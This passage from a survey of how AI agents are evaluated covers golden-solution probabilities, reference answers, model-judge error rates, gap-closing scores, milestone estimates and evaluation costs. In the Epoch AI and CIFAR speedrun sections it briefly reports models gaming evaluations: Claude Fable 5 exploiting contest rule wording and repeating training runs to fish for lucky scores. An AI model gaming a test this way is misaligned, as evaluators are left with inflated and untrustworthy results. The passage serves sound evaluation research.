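where G is the average probability and a, b and c are constants that the evaluator fits separately for each k. The curve followed the models' pass rates visibly more closely than one based on the computing power used to train them. After testing forecasts on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the paper called the relationship "a robust signal for long-range forecasts".

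The forecasts depend on the fitted constants, because the raw probability is far from the pass rate. To fit them, the evaluator needs some models that sometimes succeed. If every model fails every trial, the left side of the equation is infinite and the evaluator cannot fit a curve. The GSM8K result also concerns short written solutions, which are much simpler than the transcript of an agent that works for hours.

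Most tokens in a solution also reveal little about ability. Suppose one token in the repair task decides whether the fix is right, and its probability rises from 0.05 to 0.5. The average over all 500 tokens would rise only from 0.900 to about 0.904. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) addresses this by weighting tokens unequally. It runs expert-written solutions through a model and combines several measurements of each token with eight weighting schemes. Some schemes give more weight to rare tokens, or to places where the model is uncertain or its prediction differs from the expert's solution. A weighted average no longer falls just because a solution is long, but it is not a probability, so it gives no lower bound on the solve rate.

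All these scores require the model's probabilities for a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone can calculate those probabilities for a model with public weights, but outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a commercial model and read its replies cannot use the method.

### Matching a reference answer

A grader can compare the agent's result with a reference answer without access to the model's probabilities. Exact match is the strictest comparison, but other fixed rules can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) collected expert labels for more than 1,300 runs by web agents and found that rule-based checks rejected many valid runs, which made some agents look less successful than experts would judge them.

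Numeric answers need a tolerance, as the rejection of "96.12" in CORE-Bench showed. The right tolerance depends on how people will use the number. An error of 0.3 percent in a company's revenue may not matter by itself. But if the figures for two years are each off by 0.3 percent in opposite directions, true growth of 2 percent will look like 1.4 or 2.6 percent.

An agent can also get close to the golden answer using the wrong method. In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that answer business questions from an online marketplace's database. When asked how first-quarter revenue compared with the year before, the agent gave revenue figures within about 0.3 percent of the golden answer, but it had used the wrong table. It also left out the required breakdown into number of projects and revenue per project, which would have helped explain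 why revenue had changed.

In 30 runs on finance questions, the more capable of two model configurations used a table other than the prescribed one 15 times and skipped the required breakdown 27 times. Kolli and colleagues therefore write golden answers that specify more than a number. An answer may list the required and prohibited data sources, the dates and filters to use, the analysis steps, an acceptable range for each figure, and claims the agent must not make.

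Evaluators can limit the cost and errors of a model judge by using it only where fixed rules fail. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) checked citation entries field by field. An exact match, or a match after standardising the format, settled 94.1 percent of the fields, and a model judged the rest. A person reviewed a sample of 521 judged fields and agreed with the model judge on only 80.4 percent of them. But replacing the model judge's labels with the person's on that sample changed overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points, and leaving out all the judged fields did not change the ranking of the models being tested.

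### How accurate model judges are

For longer answers, a judge may have to do most of the grading. The evaluator gives it the question, the reference and the agent's answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) asked the judge twice, with the texts in a different order each time, because the order can affect the verdict. The judge replied 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match or 4 for an exact match, and the software divided each reply by 4 and averaged the two. Keeping both replies is useful because an average of 0.5 can mean either two partial matches or one exact match and one mismatch.

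The judge is supposed to rely on the reference, but *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) attributes some judging failures to the judge's own knowledge. For example, a judge that learned an older fact in training might reject an answer that matches an up-to-date reference.

Without a reference, the judge must work out what a correct solution looks like. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) warns that a judge that cannot solve a task may be unable to recognise a correct solution.

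*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a reference helps a model judge. The benchmark tests how well models plan a task, such as working out and splitting a restaurant bill with a given set of tools. In the main version, a model writes the whole plan before anything runs. People graded 720 of the models' answers, and five models then judged the same answers. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the people 92.2 percent of the time when given the reference and 80.8 percent of the time in a "blind" condition without it.

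The published rates imply that people accepted 413 of the 720 answers and rejected 307. With the reference, Gemini wrongly accepted 44 of the bad ones and wrongly rejected 12 of the good ones. Without it, these errors rose to 96 and 42.

Two studies of question answering found the opposite pattern, with judges wrongly rejecting far more answers than they wrongly accepted. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with official answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges used references to grade 624 answers to open-ended questions. The table gives each kind of error as a share of all graded answers.

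| What the judge graded | Agreement with people | Good work rejected | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal answers, with reference | 88.3% | 10.8% | 0.9% |
| Open-ended answers, with reference | 88.6% | 10.6% | 0.8% |
| Agent plans, with reference | 92.2% | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| Agent plans, without reference | 80.8% | 5.8% | 13.3% |

These errors can shift a model's score considerably. On the legal questions, people accepted 72.0 percent of GPT-4o's answers, but the judge accepted only 62.1 percent. The judge sometimes rejected answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough.

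The difference between answers and plans may arise because a short answer can be right in a form that the reference doesn't cover, while a long plan has more places for a judge to miss an error. The judge matters too. On the same plans, with the same references, GPT-5 made 54 wrong rejections and 28 wrong acceptances. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people 78.6 percent of the time with the reference, less often than Gemini did without it.

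A lenient judge tends to help weak models most, because they produce more bad work for it to accept. Gemini's acceptance rate was 8.3 percentage points higher than people's for the weakest planner, InternVL3.5-30B, and 1.7 points lower for the strongest, GPT-5. Its acceptance rate for its own plans was 3.3 points higher than people's, a smaller gap than for several other models, so there was no clear sign that it favoured its own plans.

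### Correct work that differs from the reference

The main objection to comparing an agent's work with a reference is that many tasks have more than one good solution. Sun and colleagues tell their judge to check whether a plan would work, not whether it resembles the reference. A step that differs from the reference counts as a logical error only if it causes a problem, such as using a result that is not available yet.

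A judge scoring against a golden solution may reject correct plans that differ from it. Gemini accepted 50 of 54 such plans that humans had judged correct (92.6 percent), compared with 209 of 213 correct plans that followed the reference (98.1 percent). With only four errors in each group, the size of the gap is uncertain. GPT-5 did better on the plans that differed (96.3 percent) than on those that followed the reference (90.1 percent), so judges do not always penalise originality.

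These results suggest that a good judge can use a reference as an example instead of a template. They provide less evidence about how a judge would handle solutions that nobody thought of, because a person had to recognise each of the 54 plans as correct before it could enter the test.

### Wrong, incomplete and outdated references

A judge that compares answers perfectly will still be wrong when the reference is wrong. Of the 624 verdicts in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, 66 were wrong rejections, mostly because the references were incomplete, and only 5 were wrong acceptances. The study also looked at 26 answers that an existing dataset had marked as incorrect but the study's annotators found factually correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges that received independently retrieved facts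 gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Evaluators can usually trust a match, but they should check a mismatch against other evidence before counting it as a failure.

Some reference solutions depend on a convention that the agent has no reason to share. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* found an example in Natural Plan, a set of planning problems from Google. Its trip-planning answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, so stays of three and four days fit into a six-day trip. GPT-5 counted the travel day only towards the departure city, which would make the same trip seven days long, and its measured accuracy fell. Both conventions are consistent, and the instructions could have specified which one to use in a single sentence.

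Other references start out correct but go out of date. The 101 tasks in *LiveMCP-101* use live online services. One task is to list the five most recently opened unresolved issues in a software project. The correct list can change within hours, so Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) store a procedure for finding the answer instead of the answer itself. During each test, a second agent follows this procedure while the tested agent works independently, and a judge compares the two results. On a sample of 30 tasks, the judge's scores for results agreed closely with human experts' scores (kappa above 0.85).

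The stored procedure can contain mistakes too. One of the benchmark's published examples asks for the first five video results for "AI-generated art tools", but its printed procedure searches for "AI art generator tutorial". If the test uses that procedure, an agent that follows the instructions exactly could report five videos different from those in the reference and fail. High agreement between judges and human experts would not reveal the problem if both compare answers with the same faulty reference.

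Careful review is the main protection against such faults, and it takes time. Revising the procedures for LiveMCP-101 took about 120 hours of expert work, or a little over an hour per task. Yin and colleagues also checked each task in at least three runs. For the business questions in the study by Kolli and colleagues, the expert responsible for each area drafted the golden answers and a second analyst approved them. Only 10 of the 50 questions, the ones on finance, had complete structured answers. Kolli and colleagues did not measure how often two experts working independently would write the same answer.

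Sun and colleagues used a language model to draft many of their references and then checked them with software, other model prompts and people. Two reviewers independently examined each of the 1,109 tasks that ask for a complete plan, and a third settled disagreements. Independent review matters because a reviewer who sees another's verdict may simply accept it. If a reviewer corrected a task, someone else had to recheck the whole task.

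### Measuring the distance to a human result

Some tasks have no correct answer, only better and worse results. The evaluator can then place the agent's score on a scale that runs from a baseline to a reference result:

share of the gap closed = (S − B)/(R − B),

where S is the agent's score, B is the baseline and R is the reference, often the best human result. If the baseline is 40, the reference is 60 and the agent scores 55, it has closed 75 percent of the gap. METR's adjustment for the human patches that maintainers rejected is the same formula with a baseline of zero. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) also compares agents with both a baseline method and the top human solution, using tasks from machine-learning competitions.

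The baseline affects the score as much as the reference does. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave agents four scientific tasks and access to published specialist models for those tasks. The baseline was the score the agent's language model got when answering directly, and the reference was the specialist model's score.

One task was to estimate the redshift of galaxies, a measure related to their distance, from images. On the scoring scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is as good as guessing the average for every galaxy. The language model alone scored −2.701 and the specialist scored 0.753. The agents averaged −0.109, slightly worse than guessing the average, but by the formula they closed 75 percent of the gap between the language model and the specialist. Guessing the average every time would have closed 78 percent. To guard against this, Wiedmann and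 colleagues also report whether each run clearly beat a trivial answer, and 54 percent of the completed runs on this task did not.

Their averages also leave out unfinished runs. On an RNA folding task, agents closed 85 percent of the gap in completed runs, but they completed only 62 percent of their runs. Counting unfinished runs as no improvement would lower the figure to about 53 percent.

The formula doesn't make sense when the reference is worse than the baseline. On one set of astronomy questions, the specialist model answered 67.1 percent correctly, while the language model alone answered 96.7 percent. An agent that matched the reference would be counted as closing the gap even though it did worse than the baseline. Wiedmann and colleagues included this task to see whether agents would ignore the specialist. The agents averaged 68.5 percent, so many probably relied on it.

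A small gap between the baseline and the reference also makes the score noisy. If the reference beats the baseline by only 2 points, a random change of half a point in the agent's score changes the share of the gap closed by 25 percentage points. The evaluator then needs to run the baseline and the reference repeatedly, as well as the agent.

### Epoch AI's test of research ability

An agent can close much of the gap without discovering anything new. Prime Intellect had agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, so an agent that reached 2,945 would have closed half the gap. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

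In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether agents could invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing baseline. The reference was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method devised by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

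GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Sol's score depended on what the evaluators compared. On a generous reading, it achieved 35 percent of the gain, but its method made training much slower. The 15 percent figure comes from comparing results after similar amounts of time and counting only the part of the method that was within the rules. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Accepting the reported scores at face value would have credited the models for this luck. Fable 5's notes described some of these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

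Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training did not fully match it either. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method derived from a partial reconstruction of the human one. Its result shows some ability to implement a known idea but is little evidence of an ability to invent one. The test compares agents with one human method on one problem, so 15 percent is not a general measure of how close AI is to human researchers. The agents did not have to find the same method, because any new technique with an equal gain would have scored 100 percent.

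An agent can score higher than the human reference on this scale. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94 percent accuracy as quickly as possible on a single graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 beat the previous best solution, so it would score above 100 percent, but it also exploited the wording of the rules. When an agent beats the reference, the evaluator therefore has to check whether it found a better method or a loophole.

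## Choosing and combining the methods

The DeepMind team used the four methods in a fixed order. They first ran the whole task several times and reported the success rate if any run succeeded. If every run failed, they tested the milestones separately. An expert then guided the agent through any milestone it had failed every time, and the team calculated the probability of the golden solution only for milestones where the guided runs also failed.

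Each successive method gives an estimate where the previous one gave none, but adds an assumption. Milestones give an estimate for an agent that has never finished the task, but they assume that successes follow the planned route and that the prepared states resemble those the agent would reach. Guided runs give an estimate for a milestone the agent never passes alone, assuming that an action's place on the list shows how likely the agent was to take it. The golden solution gives an estimate even for an agent that makes no progress, but that estimate equals the solve rate only if the agent has no other way to succeed.

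The fallback applies to each milestone separately, so the final figure for one task can mix all these assumptions. Suppose an agent passes one milestone in 8 of 10 runs and another in 5 of 10, needs 6 bits of help at a third (a probability of 1 in 64), and has a 1 in a billion chance of writing the golden solution to a fourth. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about 1 in 160 billion. The result is this small almost entirely because of the last probability, which mostly reflects how many ways there are to word the solution.

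The order also creates a bias. In 100 full trials of the repair task, there is a 22 percent chance of at least one success, and the evaluator then reports 1 percent or more, at least four times the true rate. Otherwise the evaluator uses the chained milestone estimate, which averages the correct 0.25 percent. Over many evaluations, the reported figure averages about 0.44 percent, although both methods are unbiased here when used alone, because the milestone estimate replaces the zeros that would have balanced the lucky successes. An evaluator can avoid this bias by deciding in advance which method will provide the main figure and publishing the other result beside it.

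### One agent, very different numbers

For the same agent in the repair task, end-to-end scoring and the chained estimate both give the true success rate of 1 in 400 on average. The guided run gave 1 in 288, and golden-solution scoring gave 1 in 10^23.

To follow progress over time, evaluators should score every model with the same method. An evaluator who scored an older model by its golden-solution probability and a newer one by milestones could report an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude even if the two models were equally capable. Evaluators who have to switch methods can score at least one model with both, so that readers can see how much of the change comes from the method.

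### Running costs

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, a little under $2 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports that testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in model fees. These prices mostly cover single runs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) calculates that running everything eight times would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

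Harder tasks cost far more to evaluate. PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and the same article puts one full evaluation at about $9,500. Running an agent built on OpenAI's o1 costs about $400 per paper, and grading with a small model adds $66. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $830 per paper, about twice as much as running the agent. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, the speaker estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

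Evaluators can save money by keeping only tasks that past agents solved 30 to 70 percent of the time. This cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking of agents. It doesn't help with dangerous capabilities, where evaluators mainly want to know about tasks that agents rarely complete.

### The price of a success

A low solve rate may offer little protection if runs are cheap. The security company Irregular therefore recommends reporting the expected cost per success, which is the cost per run divided by the solve rate. In Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a leading model solved one cybersecurity challenge in 1.7 percent of runs at $3.81 each, so a success cost $224 on average. On another challenge, it succeeded in 4.16 percent of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

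The successful runs on the second challenge cost $7.15 each because the agent stopped when it reached the goal, while failed runs continued to the limit. If every success had come within the first $15 of spending, stopping all runs at that point would have reduced the cost per success to about $350. An attacker who abandons unpromising runs early may therefore pay much less per success than the evaluator's figure.

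Cost per solved task is also useful for comparing agents. On a benchmark of 300 web tasks, one agent solved 40 percent for $1,577, or about $13 per solved task, while another solved 42 percent for $171, or about $1.40 per solved task.

At $4 per trial, a success on the repair task takes 400 trials on average, or $1,600. Reaching a 95 percent chance of at least one success takes about 1,200 trials, or $4,800. Someone also has to recognise the success, and inspecting 400 results at $5 each would add $2,000, although an attacker can often see at once whether a break-in worked.

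If no trial succeeds, the evaluator can still calculate a lower bound on the average cost of a success. After a hundred failures at $4 each, that bound is about $135, with 95 percent confidence. Irregular advises evaluators to state how much they spent on unsolved tasks, because failure after $10,000 of attempts is much more informative than failure after $2. It also suggests publishing token counts, since prices fall.

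Expected cost matters most when attackers can try many targets and lose little by failing. If one failed attempt would alert the defenders, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more.

### The price of human work

Milestones take work to set up. In UK AISI's version of the DeepMind tasks, each task has its own milestone configuration and set-up instructions. The solutions and hints are in an encrypted archive to keep them out of training data. By default, a person must approve every step the agent takes, even in end-to-end trials, because the agent has unrestricted access to the web and local files. A hundred trials of 30 steps would require up to 3,000 approvals, or more than eight hours at ten seconds each.

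ContextQA, a company that sells testing software, cites a price of $5 to $50 per item for human review, compared with a fraction of a cent for a model judge. This is a rough guide at best. At $100 an hour, $50 buys half an hour of a reviewer's time, which is not long for reading an agent's transcript or a research paper. Model judges can also be expensive when the work is long, as in the PaperBench figures.

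The table below compares costs for the repair task. It assumes $4 for a full trial, $2 for an attempt at one stage and $100 for an hour of skilled labour. Writing a golden solution takes four hours, and turning it into milestones with checks and a prepared state takes four more. The expert guides three runs of up to 30 steps and sees up to 16 actions at each step, or at most 1,440 actions in total. Reading all 1,440 at half a minute each takes 12 hours.

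| Method | Model cost | Labour | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 end-to-end trials | $400 | none | $400 | Solve rate, typical error 0.50 points |
| 960 end-to-end trials | $3,840 | none | $3,840 | Solve rate, typical error 0.16 points |
| Chained estimate, 100 attempts per stage | $400 | $800 | $1,200 | Planned-route solve rate, typical error 0.16 points |
| Three guided runs | up to $192 | up to $1,200 | up to $1,392 | Bits of help |
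| Golden-solution probability | under $1 | $400 | about $400 | Lower bound on the solve rate |

The time an expert spends reading in guided runs varies widely, because the expert stops at the first useful action. If the third action on the list is usually the first useful one, the reading takes a little over two hours instead of 12.

Whether milestones save money depends on the price of a trial. With these assumptions, the chained estimate is cheaper than 960 full trials if a full trial costs more than about 93 cents. If the milestones took 40 hours to prepare instead of eight, the break-even price would be about $4.65. Reusing the milestones to test ten models would divide the break-even price by ten. Milestones are therefore most worthwhile for expensive tasks that evaluators will reuse.

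### The four methods side by side

| Method | What it estimates | Direction of error | Main cost | What it shows about failures | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end scoring | Solve rate by any route | None on average if the grader is sound | Many full trials | Little, unless someone reads the transcripts | Any task with a checkable outcome |
| Chained milestone estimate | Solve rate by the planned route | Usually too low, sometimes too high from a golden starting state | Defining milestones and preparing states | Which stage the agent fails | Tasks with one sensible order |
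| Expert best-of-N | Help needed, in bits | Usually far too low when converted to a solve rate | Expert reading | Which step needs help | Stages the agent never passes alone |
| Golden-solution probability | Probability of one exact text | Too low, often by many orders of magnitude | Writing the solution and getting the model's probabilities | Which parts of the solution the model finds unlikely | Comparing models that make no progress |

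Comparing the agent's result with a reference answer belongs in the first row, because it grades the outcome of a full trial.

### Installing and configuring software

Suppose an agent has to download a database program, install it, configure it, start it and connect it to a website. Each stage depends on the one before, and code can check each one. If the agent rarely completes the task, the chained milestone estimate is the best main method. Later stages should start from copies of the agent's own successful runs, including its remaining budget. Copying is easiest when the task involves no outside accounts. UK AISI lists five milestones for a similar task, installing a language model, that an agent can complete without a web browser.

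The check is to run full trials and score only the final state. If the agent passes the five stages 90, 50, 30, 60 and 25 percent of the time, the chained estimate is 2 percent, so about 2 of 100 full trials should succeed. If that estimate were right, eight or more successes would occur only about 1 time in 1,000, so a result that high means the agent has probably found another route. Zero successes would still occur 13 percent of the time, so they would be only weak evidence that the estimate is too high. The check is therefore better at detecting an estimate that is too low, which is the more common error and the more dangerous one in a safety evaluation.

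If the agent fails every attempt at one stage, a guided run can show whether it ever proposes the right command. The evaluator should report that result separately and not multiply it into the solve rate.

### An open-ended programming job

The task of building an appointment website for a clinic has no fixed order of work and many good solutions, so the main grading method should be end-to-end scoring, with hidden tests of what the finished site does.

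The evaluator can still give partial credit for features of the finished site, such as letting patients book and cancel and preventing two patients from taking the same slot. An average of these scores can be misleading, because a site that allows double bookings is useless to the clinic however well the rest works. Anthropic describes a hybrid scoring method that would help here, in which some checks are compulsory and others add to a weighted score.

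Experts should review a random sample of the passes and fails, and someone should read enough transcripts to detect cheating. Before running the agent at scale, the evaluator can also check whether two experts independently reach the same verdict, which is Anthropic's test of a good task. If two web developers disagree about several trial websites, the instructions or criteria need revising, and more runs won't fix that. Review will probably be the largest expense. A hundred runs at $2 each cost $200, but expert review of 30 results at $50 each costs $1,500.

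### A research question with a known answer

When a research question has a known answer, end-to-end scoring against that answer is the natural main method, because checking a match takes almost no effort. However, it can give credit to an agent that got the right number for the wrong reason.

Ghosh (2026) writes in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, that building an evaluation includes checking that its results support the claims people make from them. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, describes a worked example in which agents had to fit curves to the peaks in a spectrum of light scattered by graphene and calculate a ratio that indicates how many defects the material has. The guide's developers wrote a shortcut script that read the height of each peak without fitting any curves. The script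 got the expected ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The developers then added checks on the fitted values for each peak.

Those checks grade more of the result, not the order in which the agent worked, so they still allow other valid methods as long as the instructions ask for the fitted values. A deliberately lazy solution like this script is a good test of any grader that compares results with known answers, because it shows whether one correct number is enough evidence of the skill.

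Transcripts are a second check because they show why runs failed. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 runs, 11 because it produced no results file and two because of bad fits. With three runs on each of eight tasks, 11 of the 13 files it did produce would have been correct. Its main problem was failing to deliver a file, though its pass rate of under 50 percent would by itself have suggested that it was bad at fitting curves.

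### Where published advice differs

Anthropic's January 2026 guide favours grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, but also recommends partial credit. In its example, a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. The two recommendations are compatible if each part leaves something a grader can check afterwards, such as a record that the customer passed an identity check, but they conflict when the only sign of progress is a particular sequence of steps.

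Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends that evaluations ideally capture gradual improvement, for example through milestones, instead of a simple pass or fail. Developers cannot test a model constantly during training, so they need a warning before it reaches a dangerous level. The paper also notes that ethics or cost can rule out an end-to-end test. For example, evaluators cannot ethically check whether an amateur with an AI model could build a biological weapon, so they test parts of the process instead.

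In the earlier account of their experiments, Højmark and colleagues trusted only end-to-end trials for critical decisions about realistic tasks. That is sound advice when such trials are possible, but it doesn't help with the biological weapon. A reasonable compromise is to treat a high milestone estimate as a good reason to add safeguards and a low one as a poor reason to remove them, because milestone estimates are usually too low.

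*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a sequence that runs in nearly the opposite direction. Developers begin with cheap benchmarks that compare a new model with one they already consider safe. If the new model is stronger, they test specific skills that experts consider bottlenecks to causing harm. If it passes those tests too, they may simulate large parts of the threat from end to end. The DeepMind sequence instead starts with the whole task and moves to finer measurements when the agent fails. An evaluator can use the Forum's sequence to decide which models need a full simulation, then DeepMind's to learn something from the simulations those models fail.

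The Forum also suggests that developers measure during training how well a model predicts scientific or technical text. This measure is closely related to the golden-solution score and gives an early signal, before the model can do well on ordinary benchmarks.

### Official guidance in 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), covers automated evaluations. It formally excludes evaluations of agents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

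The network wants evaluators to decide deliberately whether to automate grading, because automation can lead them to test skills that software can easily score instead of the ones they care about. They should compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and read transcripts, particularly of failed runs. The statistic they report should suit the purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk. Evaluators who adjust prompts or settings to get the best from a model should do so on separate tasks from those used for the final score. The same precaution would make sense for milestones, since an evaluator who revises them after watching one model may fit them to that model's habits.

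The US standards agency NIST has published several drafts for public comment. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January, introduces voluntary guidance for testing language models and agents. It describes automated benchmarks as particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective. A draft from August instead gives organisations a four-stage method for building tests around their own objectives, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026).

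Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that a benchmark should produce diagnostic results, not just an average score. He also recommends trying out scoring criteria with human judges and using control submissions to check grading quality. The lazy curve-fitting script shows what such a control can reveal.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (November 2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, the extent to which a system improves a person's ability to do a task. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. Expert best-of-N instead measures how much help an agent needs from a person. If the main concern is misuse by people who would do much of the work themselves, an uplift study may reflect the real risk more closely than any of the four methods.
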